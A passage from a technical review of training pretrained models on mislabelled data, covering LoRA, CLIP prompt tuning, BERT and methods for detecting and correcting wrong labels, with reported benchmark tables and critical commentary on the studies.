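where γ is now the learning rate and σᵣ the strength of the weakest part of the true pattern that a rank-r update learns. At 40% noise the switch comes 2.5 times earlier than at 10%, which agrees with the shorter plateau that Tänzer and colleagues saw in BERT at higher noise. The effect of rank is harder to square with the formula. Steele reports that memorization began earlier at higher ranks and calls this consistent with the theorem. But a higher rank includes weaker parts of the pattern, so σᵣ gets smaller and the formula puts the switch later. Full fine-tuning has the same two phases, in any case, so their existence can't explain why LoRA would be more robust.

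Steele did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning and leaves that to future work. The preprint cites *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that LoRA is more robust. The preprint's reference list gives the wrong title and authors for the CleaR paper, which is a reason to check its other citations before relying on them. The direct evidence therefore comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' BERT models, and it is strong for random errors but weak for realistic ones.

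### Tuning only the prompt of an image classifier

CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions, can classify images without any training on the task. It converts the image into a vector, converts each class name into a vector using a phrase such as "a photo of a beagle", and picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. Prompt tuning replaces "a photo of a" with trainable vectors shared by all classes and keeps the rest of the model frozen.

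Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, trained on 16 images per class with symmetric noise. They compared prompt tuning with methods that change other parts of CLIP. These are results for OxfordPets, a set of photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, and UCF101, a set of human actions:

| What training can change | OxfordPets, clean | OxfordPets, 50% noise | UCF101, clean | UCF101, 50% noise |
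|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, random start | 74.8% | 36.6% | 67.2% | 31.1% |
| Linear classifier, started from CLIP's class vectors | 81.5% | 44.2% | 71.9% | 38.0% |
| Whole text encoder | 84.4% | 41.2% | 73.7% | 37.9% |
| Shared prompt and class names | 85.4% | 50.5% | 73.0% | 40.4% |
| Class names only | 85.0% | 53.2% | 72.7% | 44.6% |
| Shared prompt only | 87.9% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 60.9% |

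The linear probe did worst here, though it was the robust choice on CIFAR-10N. The amount of training data probably explains the difference. Sixteen images for each of 37 breeds make 592, and CLIP's ResNet-50 produces 1,024 features for each image. With more features than images, a linear classifier can almost always fit any labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a probe there has to learn a rule that works for most of them.

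Prompt tuning is robust because the class names stay fixed, not because it has few parameters. The 16 shared vectors contain 8,192 numbers, many more than there are training images. To fit a pug labelled "beagle", a linear classifier can move the "beagle" vector toward that one pug. Changing a shared prompt shifts the vectors of all 37 breeds together, so a change that fits the mislabelled pug usually makes the fit worse for correctly labelled images. Wu and colleagues suggest that the fixed names preserve CLIP's knowledge of which classes resemble each other. When they let training change the names as well, most of the robustness disappeared.

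They also measured the effect directly in models trained with 50% noise. In every epoch, they fed each model 64 correctly labelled and 64 mislabelled images and compared the sizes of the two gradients. The ratio of the mislabelled images' gradient to the correctly labelled images' gradient was smaller in prompt tuning than in linear probing on all four datasets.

A method that is more robust than a linear probe may still not be worth using, because CLIP is useful without any further training. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models* that, with enough label noise, ordinary prompt tuning becomes less accurate than CLIP with no further training. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which produces the largest gradients for the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability. A network trained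 from scratch becomes confident only after it has learned the pattern, but CLIP is confident from the start. Suppose CLIP gives an image of a car the probabilities 0.98 for "car" and 0.01 each for "dog" and "horse", and the label is "dog". The gradients on the three class scores are 0.98, −0.99 and 0.01, and their absolute values sum to 1.98. With the correct label, the sum would be only 0.04.

Li and colleagues change the loss by applying softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, a second time to the probabilities themselves. If p are the first probabilities, q the second and y the given label, the gradient for class i becomes

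pᵢ · [(qᵢ − 1 if i = y, otherwise qᵢ) + p_y − Σⱼ pⱼqⱼ].

For the mislabelled car, the total falls from 1.98 to 0.03. If CLIP instead gives a probability of 0.5 to "car", 0.4 to "dog" and 0.1 to "horse", the total for the label "dog" falls only from 1.2 to 0.49. Training then relies mostly on images for which CLIP spreads its probability over several classes. Li and colleagues tested this on nine datasets, with up to 80% symmetric and 40% pair-flip noise, and report better results than more complicated methods with more settings to tune.

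Their theoretical guarantee adds little to this. For symmetric noise, it bounds how much worse the loss on clean data can be after training on noisy labels. The bound contains a logarithm that equals 1 for any number of classes, so it simplifies to η/(1 − η), where η is the noise rate. The new loss can vary by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative at noise rates of 50% or more, including the 60% and 80% used in the experiments.

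The method also depends on CLIP's confident predictions being correct. If CLIP confidently mistakes one breed for another, the correct labels for those images look like errors, and the second softmax suppresses them too. Prompt tuning with this loss can therefore refine what CLIP has already learned, but it will be slow to correct CLIP's confident mistakes.

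## What classic noisy-label methods add to a pretrained model

Researchers developed many methods for training a network from random weights on data with wrong labels before most practitioners started from pretrained models. Most of these methods rely on early learning or on knowing how the errors arose. Pretraining greatly affects early learning but not how the errors arose.

### Four families and their assumptions

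Loss correction multiplies the model's predicted probabilities for the true classes by the transition matrix to predict the noisy label, and training compares this prediction with the label in the dataset. Suppose annotators label 40% of cats "dog" and 20% of dogs "cat". If the model assigns probability 1 to "cat" for an image, the corrected probability of the label "dog" is 0.4, so a cat labelled "dog" adds only −ln 0.4 = 0.92 to the loss. The method needs a known or estimated matrix and assumes that errors depend only on the true class. Pretraining may improve the estimate, but it can't make errors depend only on the true class. A flexible model can also still lower its loss by memorizing wrong labels, since predicting "dog" for that cat would reduce the loss to −ln 0.8 = 0.22.

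Robust losses, such as generalized cross-entropy, reduce the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. They work if such labels are usually wrong. A pretrained model can make sensible predictions from the first training step, which helps the method where those predictions are correct and slows learning where they are not. When Li and colleagues tuned CLIP's prompt on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, generalized cross-entropy raised accuracy from 74.0% to 84.5%, compared with 82.3% for their own double-softmax loss. For a linear probe on DINOv2 features, robust losses made almost no difference.

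Co-teaching trains two networks together. In each batch, each network selects the examples with the lowest losses, and the other network trains only on those. The noise rate determines how many examples to drop, so the method assumes that this rate is known. It also assumes that wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones. Pretraining usually widens this gap in loss when the errors are random, but may close it when the errors follow a pattern that the pretrained features already represent.

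*DivideMix* (2020) also trains two networks, starting with a warm-up on all the noisy labels. It then fits two bell curves to the losses, keeps the labels of the examples that are probably clean, and treats the rest as unlabelled data. This assumes that the warm-up ends before the networks have memorized many errors. *Combining Self-Supervised and Supervised Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that the warm-up can overfit at extreme noise rates. Pretraining gives the warm-up better features to start from, but it probably makes the unlabelled examples less valuable, because the model has already learned general features.

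### The negative result for BERT

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, tested whether classic noisy-label methods improve a fine-tuned BERT. They used AG News (108,000 training texts in four topics), IMDB (about 21,000 film reviews, positive or negative) and the small Yorùbá and Hausa news datasets, which were labelled by automatic rules. They added symmetric or pair-flip errors to AG News and IMDB. The two types of error are the same on IMDB because it has only two classes.

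Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with co-teaching, two kinds of loss correction, and label smoothing, which mixes each label with a small equal probability for every class. Co-teaching was given the true noise rate. One loss correction was given the true transition matrix, and the other learned its matrix during training. They stopped every run at its best score on a noisy validation set, except for one series of ordinary fine-tuning runs that continued until the training loss converged. The table gives accuracy on clean test data, averaged over five runs for AG News and IMDB and ten for the other two datasets.

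| Dataset and noise | Ordinary, trained to the end | Ordinary, stopped early | Co-teaching | True matrix | Learned matrix | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% symmetric | 84.5 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| AG News, 60% symmetric | 61.6 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| AG News, 70% symmetric | 43.8 | 85.5 | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| AG News, 20% pair-flip | 90.5 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 93.0 | 93.6 |
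| AG News, 40% pair-flip | 76.1 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 92.4 |
| AG News, 45% pair-flip | 64.7 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 92.9 | 88.9 | 90.9 |
| IMDB, 20% | 86.3 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| IMDB, 40% | 65.1 | 85.9 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| IMDB, 45% | 59.0 | 80.1 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 80.6 |
| Yorùbá, 33% from rules | 63.9 | 64.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 65.4 |
| Hausa, 50% from rules | 47.0 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 46.6 | 35.4 | 46.4 |

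With clean labels, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94.4% on AG News, 94.0% on IMDB, 74.5% on Yorùbá and 83.6% on Hausa.

Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the methods do not improve BERT's peak accuracy under any noise they tested. Knowing the true noise matrix added 4 points on AG News at 45% pair-flip noise, several times the spread between runs. But the true matrix is unknown in practice, and the gain disappeared when BERT had to learn one. Co-teaching's lead of about 3.5 points on IMDB is less certain, since accuracy with ordinary training varied by 3 to 4 points between runs there.

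On Hausa, co-teaching lost 15 points and the learned matrix lost 12. The labeling rules assign so many texts of one topic to other topics that the correct topic is no longer their most common label. Selecting low-loss examples can then reinforce the errors.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how well the loss separates correct labels from wrong ones at early stopping. On AG News with 70% symmetric noise, its AUROC for detecting wrong labels was above 90% under ordinary training. On Yorùbá and Hausa it was much lower. None of the methods raised the AUROC. Co-teaching was therefore either removing wrong labels that BERT had mostly not fit anyway or missing the ones it had fit.

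### Why final accuracy can improve while the peak stays the same

At 70% symmetric noise on AG News, BERT loses more than 40 points when trained to the end. Every method in the table avoids that loss, and so does early stopping.

Random label errors mostly don't affect BERT during its plateau, so removing the mislabelled examples or limiting their gradients changes little until memorization would begin. Such methods prevent the later drop in accuracy but don't raise its peak. To raise the peak, a method generally has to add something that ordinary training lacks, such as the true noise transition matrix, some trusted labels or a better use of the suspicious examples.

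Someone with a clean validation set can stop training at peak accuracy, so they gain nothing from a higher final accuracy. A noisy validation set is nearly as good when the errors are random and not too frequent. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on AG News, choosing the stopping point with noisy instead of clean labels lowered accuracy by 0.1 points at 40% symmetric noise and by about 2 points at 70% symmetric or 45% pair-flip noise. On IMDB, it lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at 40% noise.

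Final accuracy matters more when there are no held-out labels, or when training has to run for a fixed time. But the classic methods have settings, such as the warm-up length or the weight of an added loss term, and choosing them also requires validation data. *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best settings for DivideMix changed with the type and rate of noise, and that poor ones greatly reduced its accuracy. Anyone with a validation set good enough to tune DivideMix could also use that set to decide when to stop ordinary fine-tuning.

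Early stopping and the classic methods are both unreliable when the label errors are predictable. On Hausa, ordinary training scored 47.0% with or without early stopping, so there was no earlier peak in performance to preserve.

### Pretraining before a classic method

Results are more encouraging in image classification. In *Contrast to Divide*, Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2021) argued that classic methods fail at high noise because the network has to learn good features from noisy labels during warm-up without memorizing those labels, a problem they called the warm-up obstacle. They pretrained the network on the same images without labels, then ran DivideMix or ELR+ as usual. ELR+ extends Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularization (ELR), which keeps a model's predictions close to the running average of its earlier ones.

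*Contrast to Divide* reports an improvement of over 27% on the previous best result for CIFAR-100 at 90% noise. After training on a smaller version of WebVision, a set of web images with naturally occurring label errors, the improvement was 3%. The *Supplementary material for Contrast to Divide* also reports that the loss separated wrong labels from correct ones better at the start, and that the separation improved faster.

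Part of the gain on CIFAR-100 probably comes from pretraining alone. Szczeinca and colleagues used no noisy-label method, but pretraining with Barlow Twins, another label-free method, raised their CIFAR-100 accuracy at 80% symmetric noise from 9.7% to 30.9%.

Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, tested the same idea on five medical image datasets covering tissue slides, bone X-rays, chest X-rays, skin photographs and fetal ultrasound. They pretrained a ResNet-18 with eight label-free methods and then trained it with co-teaching or DivideMix. SimCLR and similar methods helped most. Pretraining the network to reconstruct or generate images gave worse results than starting from random weights. Freezing most of the pretrained layers also gave worse results than training all of them.

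Pretraining helped both methods much more under symmetric than under class-conditional noise. Khanal and colleagues explain that wrong labels outnumber correct ones at a lower noise rate when the noise is class-conditional. In their chest X-ray dataset, for example, COVID-19 and other lung infections could only be mistaken for each other, so the limit is 50%. Their class-conditional tests ran from 30% to 70%. For classes with a single likely confusion, three of the five rates were at or above the limit, where good features can't reveal the true label. The small average gain is therefore weak evidence about moderate class-conditional noise. The exception was the skin dataset, where each class could be mistaken for many others and pretraining still helped.

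Both studies measure what pretraining adds to a classic method, but measuring what the method adds to a pretrained model also requires a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights.

### Recent benchmarks on pretrained image models

Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison on a pretrained ResNet-50 in a paper proposing a rival method. The table shows test accuracies on CIFAR-100, and the last column uses the human labels of CIFAR-100N. SCE is a robust loss that adds a reversed cross-entropy term to the usual cross-entropy.

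| Method | 20% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 40% class-conditional | 40% instance-dependent | 40% human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.5 | 41.1 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 56.8 |
| SCE | 75.2 | 55.2 | 67.0 | 57.2 | 61.4 |
| ELR | 80.9 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| DivideMix | 84.3 | 80.7 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 72.9 |

DivideMix gained 40 points over ordinary fine-tuning at 60% symmetric noise, 16 with human errors, about 4 on WebVision, and about 5 on Clothing1M. Ordinary fine-tuning ran for 15 epochs, and its collapse between 20% and 60% noise looks like memorization. Early stopping would probably have recovered some of the gap, but it is hard to say how much because the comparison does not report peak and final accuracy separately.

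These methods take more time and memory as the model grows. On a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), DivideMix took 1,596 seconds per epoch and 31.8 GB of memory, compared with 458 seconds and 14.8 GB for Zhang and colleagues' own method. DivideMix reached 89.5% accuracy at 40% instance-dependent noise. ELR, which trains a single network, reached 91.4% with the same model and noise in another of their experiments. Better features can matter more than either method, since the linear probe on DINOv2 features, which ignores label noise, beat every ResNet-50 result in the table on CIFAR-100N.

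Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained a small two-layer network on features from a frozen pretrained model. Their dataset, ISIC2019, has 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic classes, the largest about 54 times the size of the smallest. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each class, so that rare diseases count as much as common ones. Their "cascade", adapted from an earlier method, trains a linear classifier on all the examples, then trains further networks only on examples whose label matches the previous classifier's prediction.

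| Method, on DINOv2 features | Clean labels | 40% symmetric | 40% class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| Label smoothing | 69.3 | 46.3 | 55.1 |
| Co-teaching | 63.2 | 50.5 | 35.1 |
| DivideMix | 62.1 | 49.7 | 52.1 |
| ELR | 63.4 | 55.6 | 53.3 |
| Cascade | 66.0 | 51.9 | 56.7 |

ELR beat ordinary training by 10 points under symmetric noise, even though the ordinary runs used early stopping. Under class-conditional noise, ELR did no better than ordinary training, and DivideMix did worse at every noise rate from 10% to 40%. With clean labels, co-teaching, DivideMix and ELR each reduced performance by 5 to 6 points.

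Co-teaching, which scored 35.1%, identified no images from three rare classes, including squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, although its overall accuracy was 68.1%. Images from rare classes tend to have high losses, and class-conditional errors raise those losses further, so co-teaching dropped these images along with the mislabelled ones. The same failure occurred with two other pretrained models. It did not occur on BloodMNIST, a set of blood cell images with more evenly sized classes, where co-teaching scored 94.1% against 82.3% for ordinary training under the same kind and rate of noise.

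In Li and Wang's selection test, low loss identified clean examples, but less well when the errors fell between similar classes. At 40% symmetric noise, 95.2% of the labels were correct among the 39% of examples with the lowest losses, compared with 82.2% for selection by agreement. Under class-conditional noise, low loss was slightly ahead, at 82.2% against 79.2%. These results don't support Li and Wang's broader conclusion that the low-loss assumption itself is at fault, which they based on a 53% to 61% overlap between the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels.

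A lighter option is to add a term to whatever loss is in use. In *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) compute the gap between the model's probability for the given label and its highest probability for any other class. The added term rewards large gaps but gives little weight to examples whose gap is among the smallest in the batch. Adding it improved five base methods, including a classifier on pretrained features that ignores label noise, by up to 3.4 points across six benchmarks. The method needs no second network, but the cutoff for small gaps has to be tuned on validation data.

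### When a classic method is worth its cost

A classic method is worth using only if it beats ordinary fine-tuning with early stopping and, for images, a linear probe on the best available features. For text classification with random errors, methods that train a second network improved BERT too little to justify the extra computation. Loss correction adds little computation, and is worth trying when the errors fall mostly between known pairs of classes and a relabelled sample is large enough to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as another. Hendrycks and colleagues' results with trusted labels also support using it in such cases.

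ELR or DivideMix is most worth using when someone must fine-tune a whole image model on heavily mislabelled but fairly balanced data. ELR is the sensible first choice for a large model because it needs only one network. Co-teaching is risky when some classes are rare, so anyone using it should check the accuracy of each class. Using these methods as a precaution can also hurt performance, as it did on clean skin images.

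Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiments with 100 clean sentences suggest that the money is better spent on correct labels if the errors follow a pattern the model can learn, as they did in the rule-based labels for Hausa.

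## Finding and correcting wrong labels with pretrained models

Correcting labels by hand is expensive, so it helps to know which ones to check first. A pretrained model can score each example by how likely its label is to be wrong. The practitioner then checks the highest-scoring examples, drops them, or has a model relabel them.

A detector's precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and its recall is the share of mislabelled examples that it flags. Flagging more examples raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) summarizes this trade-off. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the noise rate for a random one. Some papers instead measure how well a detector identifies correctly labelled examples, which makes the numbers look better. At 30% noise, a detector that keeps every example already has 70% precision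 by this measure.

### Loss on held-out examples

The simplest score is the loss of a fine-tuned model. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on one part of a dataset, wrong labels included, and applied it to a part it had not trained on. The score of example i is

Lᵢ = −ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the label in the dataset. If a review is labelled "positive" and the model gives that label a probability of 0.02, the score is 3.9. At a probability of 0.95 it is 0.05. People then check the examples from the highest score down. Holding the examples out matters because a model that has memorized a wrong label gives it a low loss. Tänzer and colleagues could use BERT's training losses only because BERT was still on its plateau.

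Chong and colleagues tested this on human-like errors drawn from datasets in which several people had labelled each item. One scheme replaces some final labels with those of annotators who disagreed. Another picks an annotator at random and adopts all of that person's dissenting labels, to imitate a badly trained worker. A third replaces expert labels with the crowd's majority vote wherever the two differ, to imitate errors that most of a crowd makes.

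They compared the loss with Confident Learning, an earlier method that reweights a model's predicted probabilities using an estimate of how often each true label occurs with each noisy label. The table gives the AUPR.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Confident Learning, small model | Loss, one language model | Loss, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | naturally occurring | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
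| Amazon reviews | naturally occurring | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| SNLI | 5%, dissenting annotators | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| TweetNLP | 5%, dissenting annotators | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP | 20%, crowd majority | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Chong and colleagues' headline gain of 9 to 36 points over Confident Learning was measured on Amazon and IMDB. Most of it comes from using a better model, because Confident Learning ran on simple classifiers over word vectors. When they applied Confident Learning to the three language models' predictions for SNLI and TweetNLP, the AUPR changed by at most 0.01. Across 13 language models, those with lower task loss also found errors more precisely.

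On TweetNLP with 5% label errors, the 5% of words with the highest loss contained 66% of the errors, and the top 10% contained 88%. A random 10% of words would contain about 10% of the errors.

### Votes among neighbours

A pretrained model can be used to find wrong labels without fine-tuning. The method computes the features of every example, finds the k other examples with the most similar features, and scores the example by the share of these neighbours whose label differs from its own. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2022) uses this idea, either by taking a vote among the neighbours' labels or by ranking all examples.

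The vote works because a neighbourhood usually contains more correct labels than wrong ones. Suppose a dog's 11 nearest neighbours are all dogs, and 30% of the labels are wrong. With symmetric noise over ten classes, about eight neighbours are labelled "dog" and the remaining three are spread across the other classes, so "dog" fails to win outright in only about 0.3% of cases. With pair-flip noise, all the wrong labels are "cat", and "cat" wins the vote in 7.8% of cases.

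Errors that depend on the input are harder to detect. Lim and colleagues found clusters of deer images that were mostly labelled "horse". In such a cluster, a detector that compares each label with those of neighbouring images flags the few correct labels as errors.

Some evidence also suggests that voting makes poor use of the features. *CLIPCleaner* (Feng, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, 2024) used CLIP's image features to separate correct labels from wrong ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of web images. A linear classifier trained on the noisy labels did better than a nearest-neighbour vote. As the noise rate rose, both fell behind CLIP's own classification from class names, which uses no labels.

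### Agreement between an image and its class name

The simplest test of this kind keeps a label only if CLIP picks the same class, so its results depend almost entirely on CLIP's accuracy, *a*. The test keeps a correct label whenever CLIP classifies the image correctly, which happens for a fraction *a* of the correct labels. It keeps a wrong label only if CLIP makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1) under symmetric noise with *K* classes.

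CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a, is about 64%. At 20% symmetric noise, the formula gives 64% as the share of correct labels that the test keeps, and 99.9% as the share of kept labels that are correct. *Vision-Language Models are Strong Noisy Label Detectors* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports measured values of 63.6% and 99.8%. Precision is that high only because random wrong labels rarely match CLIP's wrong predictions. If every wrong label on an image that CLIP misclassifies were the class CLIP predicts, precision would drop to about 87%.

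CLIPCleaner refines the test by having CLIP compare each image with a language model's descriptions of each class, which mention features such as an animal's colour or habitat, instead of the bare class name. The method keeps a label if CLIP ranks it first and its loss under CLIP's probabilities falls in the lower of two bell curves fitted to the losses for that class. On CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, a network trained on the kept images reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for one trained on all the images. At 10% noise the gain was only 1.6 points. However, CLIP itself classifies 90.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so at 40% noise the filter is mainly useful to someone who needs a smaller network than CLIP.

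DeFT, a method by Wei and colleagues, learns to detect wrong labels. For each class, it trains a positive and a negative prompt, each made of trainable vectors followed by the class name. An image labelled "beagle" counts as clean if it is closer to the positive beagle prompt than to the negative one. The negative prompt sets a separate threshold for each image, and the method doesn't require the noise rate as an input. For training, DeFT makes examples of wrong labels by pairing images with randomly chosen other classes, and uses the given labels, refined with CLIP's predictions, as examples of correct ones.

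On CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, with 60% symmetric label noise, DeFT kept 96.4% of the correct labels, and 93.9% of the labels it kept were correct. For selection by low loss, these figures were 82.0% and 84.1%. Fine-tuning the whole image encoder on the labels DeFT kept gave 73.1% accuracy, while fine-tuning on all the labels peaked at 55.4%. The gains were much smaller with naturally occurring errors. On Clothing1M, accuracy was 72.4% with DeFT, 69.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and 72.1% with early-learning regularization. On WebVision, DeFT was half a percentage point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning.

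*NLPrompt* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to classify all the images jointly, with the same number assigned to each class. It treats this as an optimal transport problem, choosing the assignment that minimizes the sum of the negative logarithms of the similarities between the images and their assigned class names. A label counts as noisy if it differs from the assigned class.

Suppose CLIP gives four dog photographs scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 for "beagle", and the remainder to "pug". Judged one at a time, the first three are labeled beagles. A balanced plan must assign two photographs to each breed, so it has to move one of the three to "pug". It moves the third, because that lowers the total log probability least, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 compared with 2.2 for the second. This corrects CLIP's bias if there are two dogs of each breed, but adds an error if there are three beagles.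 Pan and colleagues sampled 16 training images per class, so the classes were always balanced in their main tests. They leave unbalanced data to future work.

The method trains on the suspicious images instead of discarding them. It uses mean absolute error for these images, which limits the damage of a wrong label, and cross-entropy for the rest. An experiment on Flowers102, a set of flower photographs, supports this choice. With only 10% symmetric noise, a prompt trained on the suspicious images alone reached 90.2%, compared with 84.8% for one trained on the supposedly clean images alone. The suspicious group must have contained many correct labels, probably on flowers that CLIP misclassifies and so has the most to learn from.

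### Two adapters that memorize at different speeds

The remaining score comes from training two LoRA adapters on the same noisy data. In RACT, the detector that Steele proposes, one adapter has rank 4 and the other rank 16. After some epochs, each example gets the score

d = L₁₆ − L₄,

the loss under the high-rank adapter minus the loss under the low-rank one. Suppose a football report is labelled "business". If the low-rank adapter gives "business" a probability of 0.05 and the high-rank adapter, which has begun to memorize the error, gives it 0.4, then d is 0.92 − 3.00 = −2.08. For a correctly labelled report both losses are small and d is near zero. RACT flags examples whose d is below a negative threshold.

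Steele attributes the gap to the low-rank adapter's limited capacity. Slower memorization is a likelier cause, both of the gap and of LoRA's resistance to noise in general.

With 30% symmetric noise on AG News, RACT's precision and recall were both 91.1%. Applied to the full training set of 120,000 texts, 36,000 of them mislabelled, this means:

1. RACT finds 91.1% of the 36,000 wrong labels, about 32,800, and misses about 3,200.
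2. At a precision of 91.1%, it flags 36,000 texts in total, so about 3,200 of them have correct labels.
3. It keeps 84,000 texts, of which about 3,200 are mislabelled. The noise rate has fallen from 30% to 3.8%.

But cleaning the data did not make the classifier more accurate. RACT and ordinary cross-entropy training on all the noisy labels both reached 91.5% test accuracy (in a single run). Random errors at this rate evidently did little harm to an adapter on DistilBERT, so removing them could not help much. RACT does provide a list of suspected wrong labels, which is useful for repairing the dataset.

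Even that depends on knowing roughly how many errors there are. The detection F1 was 78.7% at 20% noise, 91.1% at 30% and 82.2% at 40%. A detector that always flags 30% of the examples would also do best at 30% noise. At 20% noise, at least a third of its flags would be false, which limits F1 to 80%. At 40% noise, it would miss at least a quarter of the errors, which limits F1 to 86%. Steele says that the threshold needs tuning, and relabelling a random sample would give the noise rate needed for this.

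Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, give the two adapters different jobs. Their method, Delora, penalizes changes in a "clean" adapter more and more heavily as training goes on, and changes in a "noisy" adapter less and less. The clean adapter therefore does most of its learning early, when the model fits the general pattern, and the noisy one picks up the errors later. A label counts as correct if its loss is lower under the clean adapter. (The formula that turns this into a probability seems to lack a minus sign, since as printed it favours the wrong labels.)

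Delora also uses GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, to select training data for its detector. The detector is trained on examples where GPT-4o independently chose the same label as the dataset, and on the same texts with randomly flipped labels. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, with 40% symmetric noise and Llama 3.1 8B as the model, 99.3% of the labels Delora kept were correct, and it kept 96.4% of the correct labels. RACT's AG News result, converted to the same two measures, is 96.2% on both.

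Yuan and colleagues' comparison with low-loss selection is less convincing. Only 60.2% of the labels this baseline kept were correct, about what random selection would give at 40% noise. Tänzer and colleagues separated correct from wrong labels far better using only BERT's loss, so Yuan and colleagues probably applied the baseline after Llama had memorized many of the errors.

### Dropping or relabelling the suspects

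Dropping suspicious examples loses data, mostly unusual examples with correct labels. Relabelling keeps the data but adds the relabeller's own errors. In the AG News example, if a model relabels the 36,000 flagged texts with 90% accuracy, it adds 3,600 new errors to the 3,200 that RACT missed, for a noise rate of 5.7% over all 120,000 texts. Dropping the flagged texts leaves a noise rate of 3.8% over 84,000 texts.

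The original errors in this example were random, but a relabeller's mistakes usually follow a pattern, such as calling every report on a football club's finances "sports". These patterned errors usually do more harm than random ones at the same rate, as they did in Khan and Misri's experiment.

The danger is greatest when the model relabels its own training data. It adds a confident mistake to the dataset, and training on that mistake makes it more confident, which Feng and colleagues call self-confirmation. The training method they pair with CLIPCleaner limits this with two confidence thresholds. It readmits a rejected example if the network comes to predict the given label with confidence above the lower threshold, but changes the label only if the network predicts a different one with confidence above the higher threshold. Confidence thresholds don't help against mistakes that the network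 makes with high confidence.

An outside judge breaks the loop, since its errors don't come from the noisy labels. LAFT, a method from 2023, uses ChatGPT in this role to help separate correct labels from wrong ones. Delora has GPT-4o relabel the suspicious texts, with examples from the clean selection in its prompt. Yuan and colleagues tested both, using the rule-labelled news datasets with Llama 3.1 8B:

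| Training method | Hausa, 50% noise | Yorùbá, 33% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 49.8% | 67.0% |
| Co-teaching | 46.5% | 66.2% |
| LAFT | 50.6% | 69.1% |
| Delora | 60.1% | 78.6% |

Delora's 10-point gain on Hausa is notable because methods that rely on the model's own losses do badly there. LAFT gained much less, but its numbers come from a paper on a competing method. On TREC with 40% pair-flip noise, Delora's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.5% when the relabelled texts were left out.

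The best way to use a judge model depends on its accuracy on the task. On TREC, GPT-4o classified only 71.4% of the test questions correctly without any training examples, and it did poorly at detecting wrong labels when Yuan and colleagues asked it directly whether each label was right. It was useful only in combination with the training data. On the film reviews of SST-5, GPT-4o scored 70.5%, while Llama scored 58.1% after training on clean labels and 55.6% after training with Delora at 40% symmetric noise. With such a judge available, it would be better to have it classify the reviews directly.

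### Where detection fails

Every detector that relies on a pretrained model's existing knowledge has trouble with fine-grained classes. CLIP picks the right class for only 39.7% of the images in Clothing1M, so keeping only the labels that match its predictions would discard about 60% of the correct ones. CLIPCleaner with its own training method reached 73.4% accuracy on this dataset, slightly below DivideMix at 74.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that selecting examples may not be the best strategy for such datasets.

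Label errors are even harder to find when the model has learned them or already makes the same mistakes, because they don't look suspicious. Chong and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning DeBERTa on noisy data and measuring its accuracy before and after they corrected the test labels they had ranked as most suspicious.

| TweetNLP test set | Measured accuracy, noisy labels | Measured accuracy, after correction | True accuracy, after correction |
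|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, dissenting annotators | 89.3% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 20% errors, crowd majority | 89.3% | 88.5% | 82.0% |

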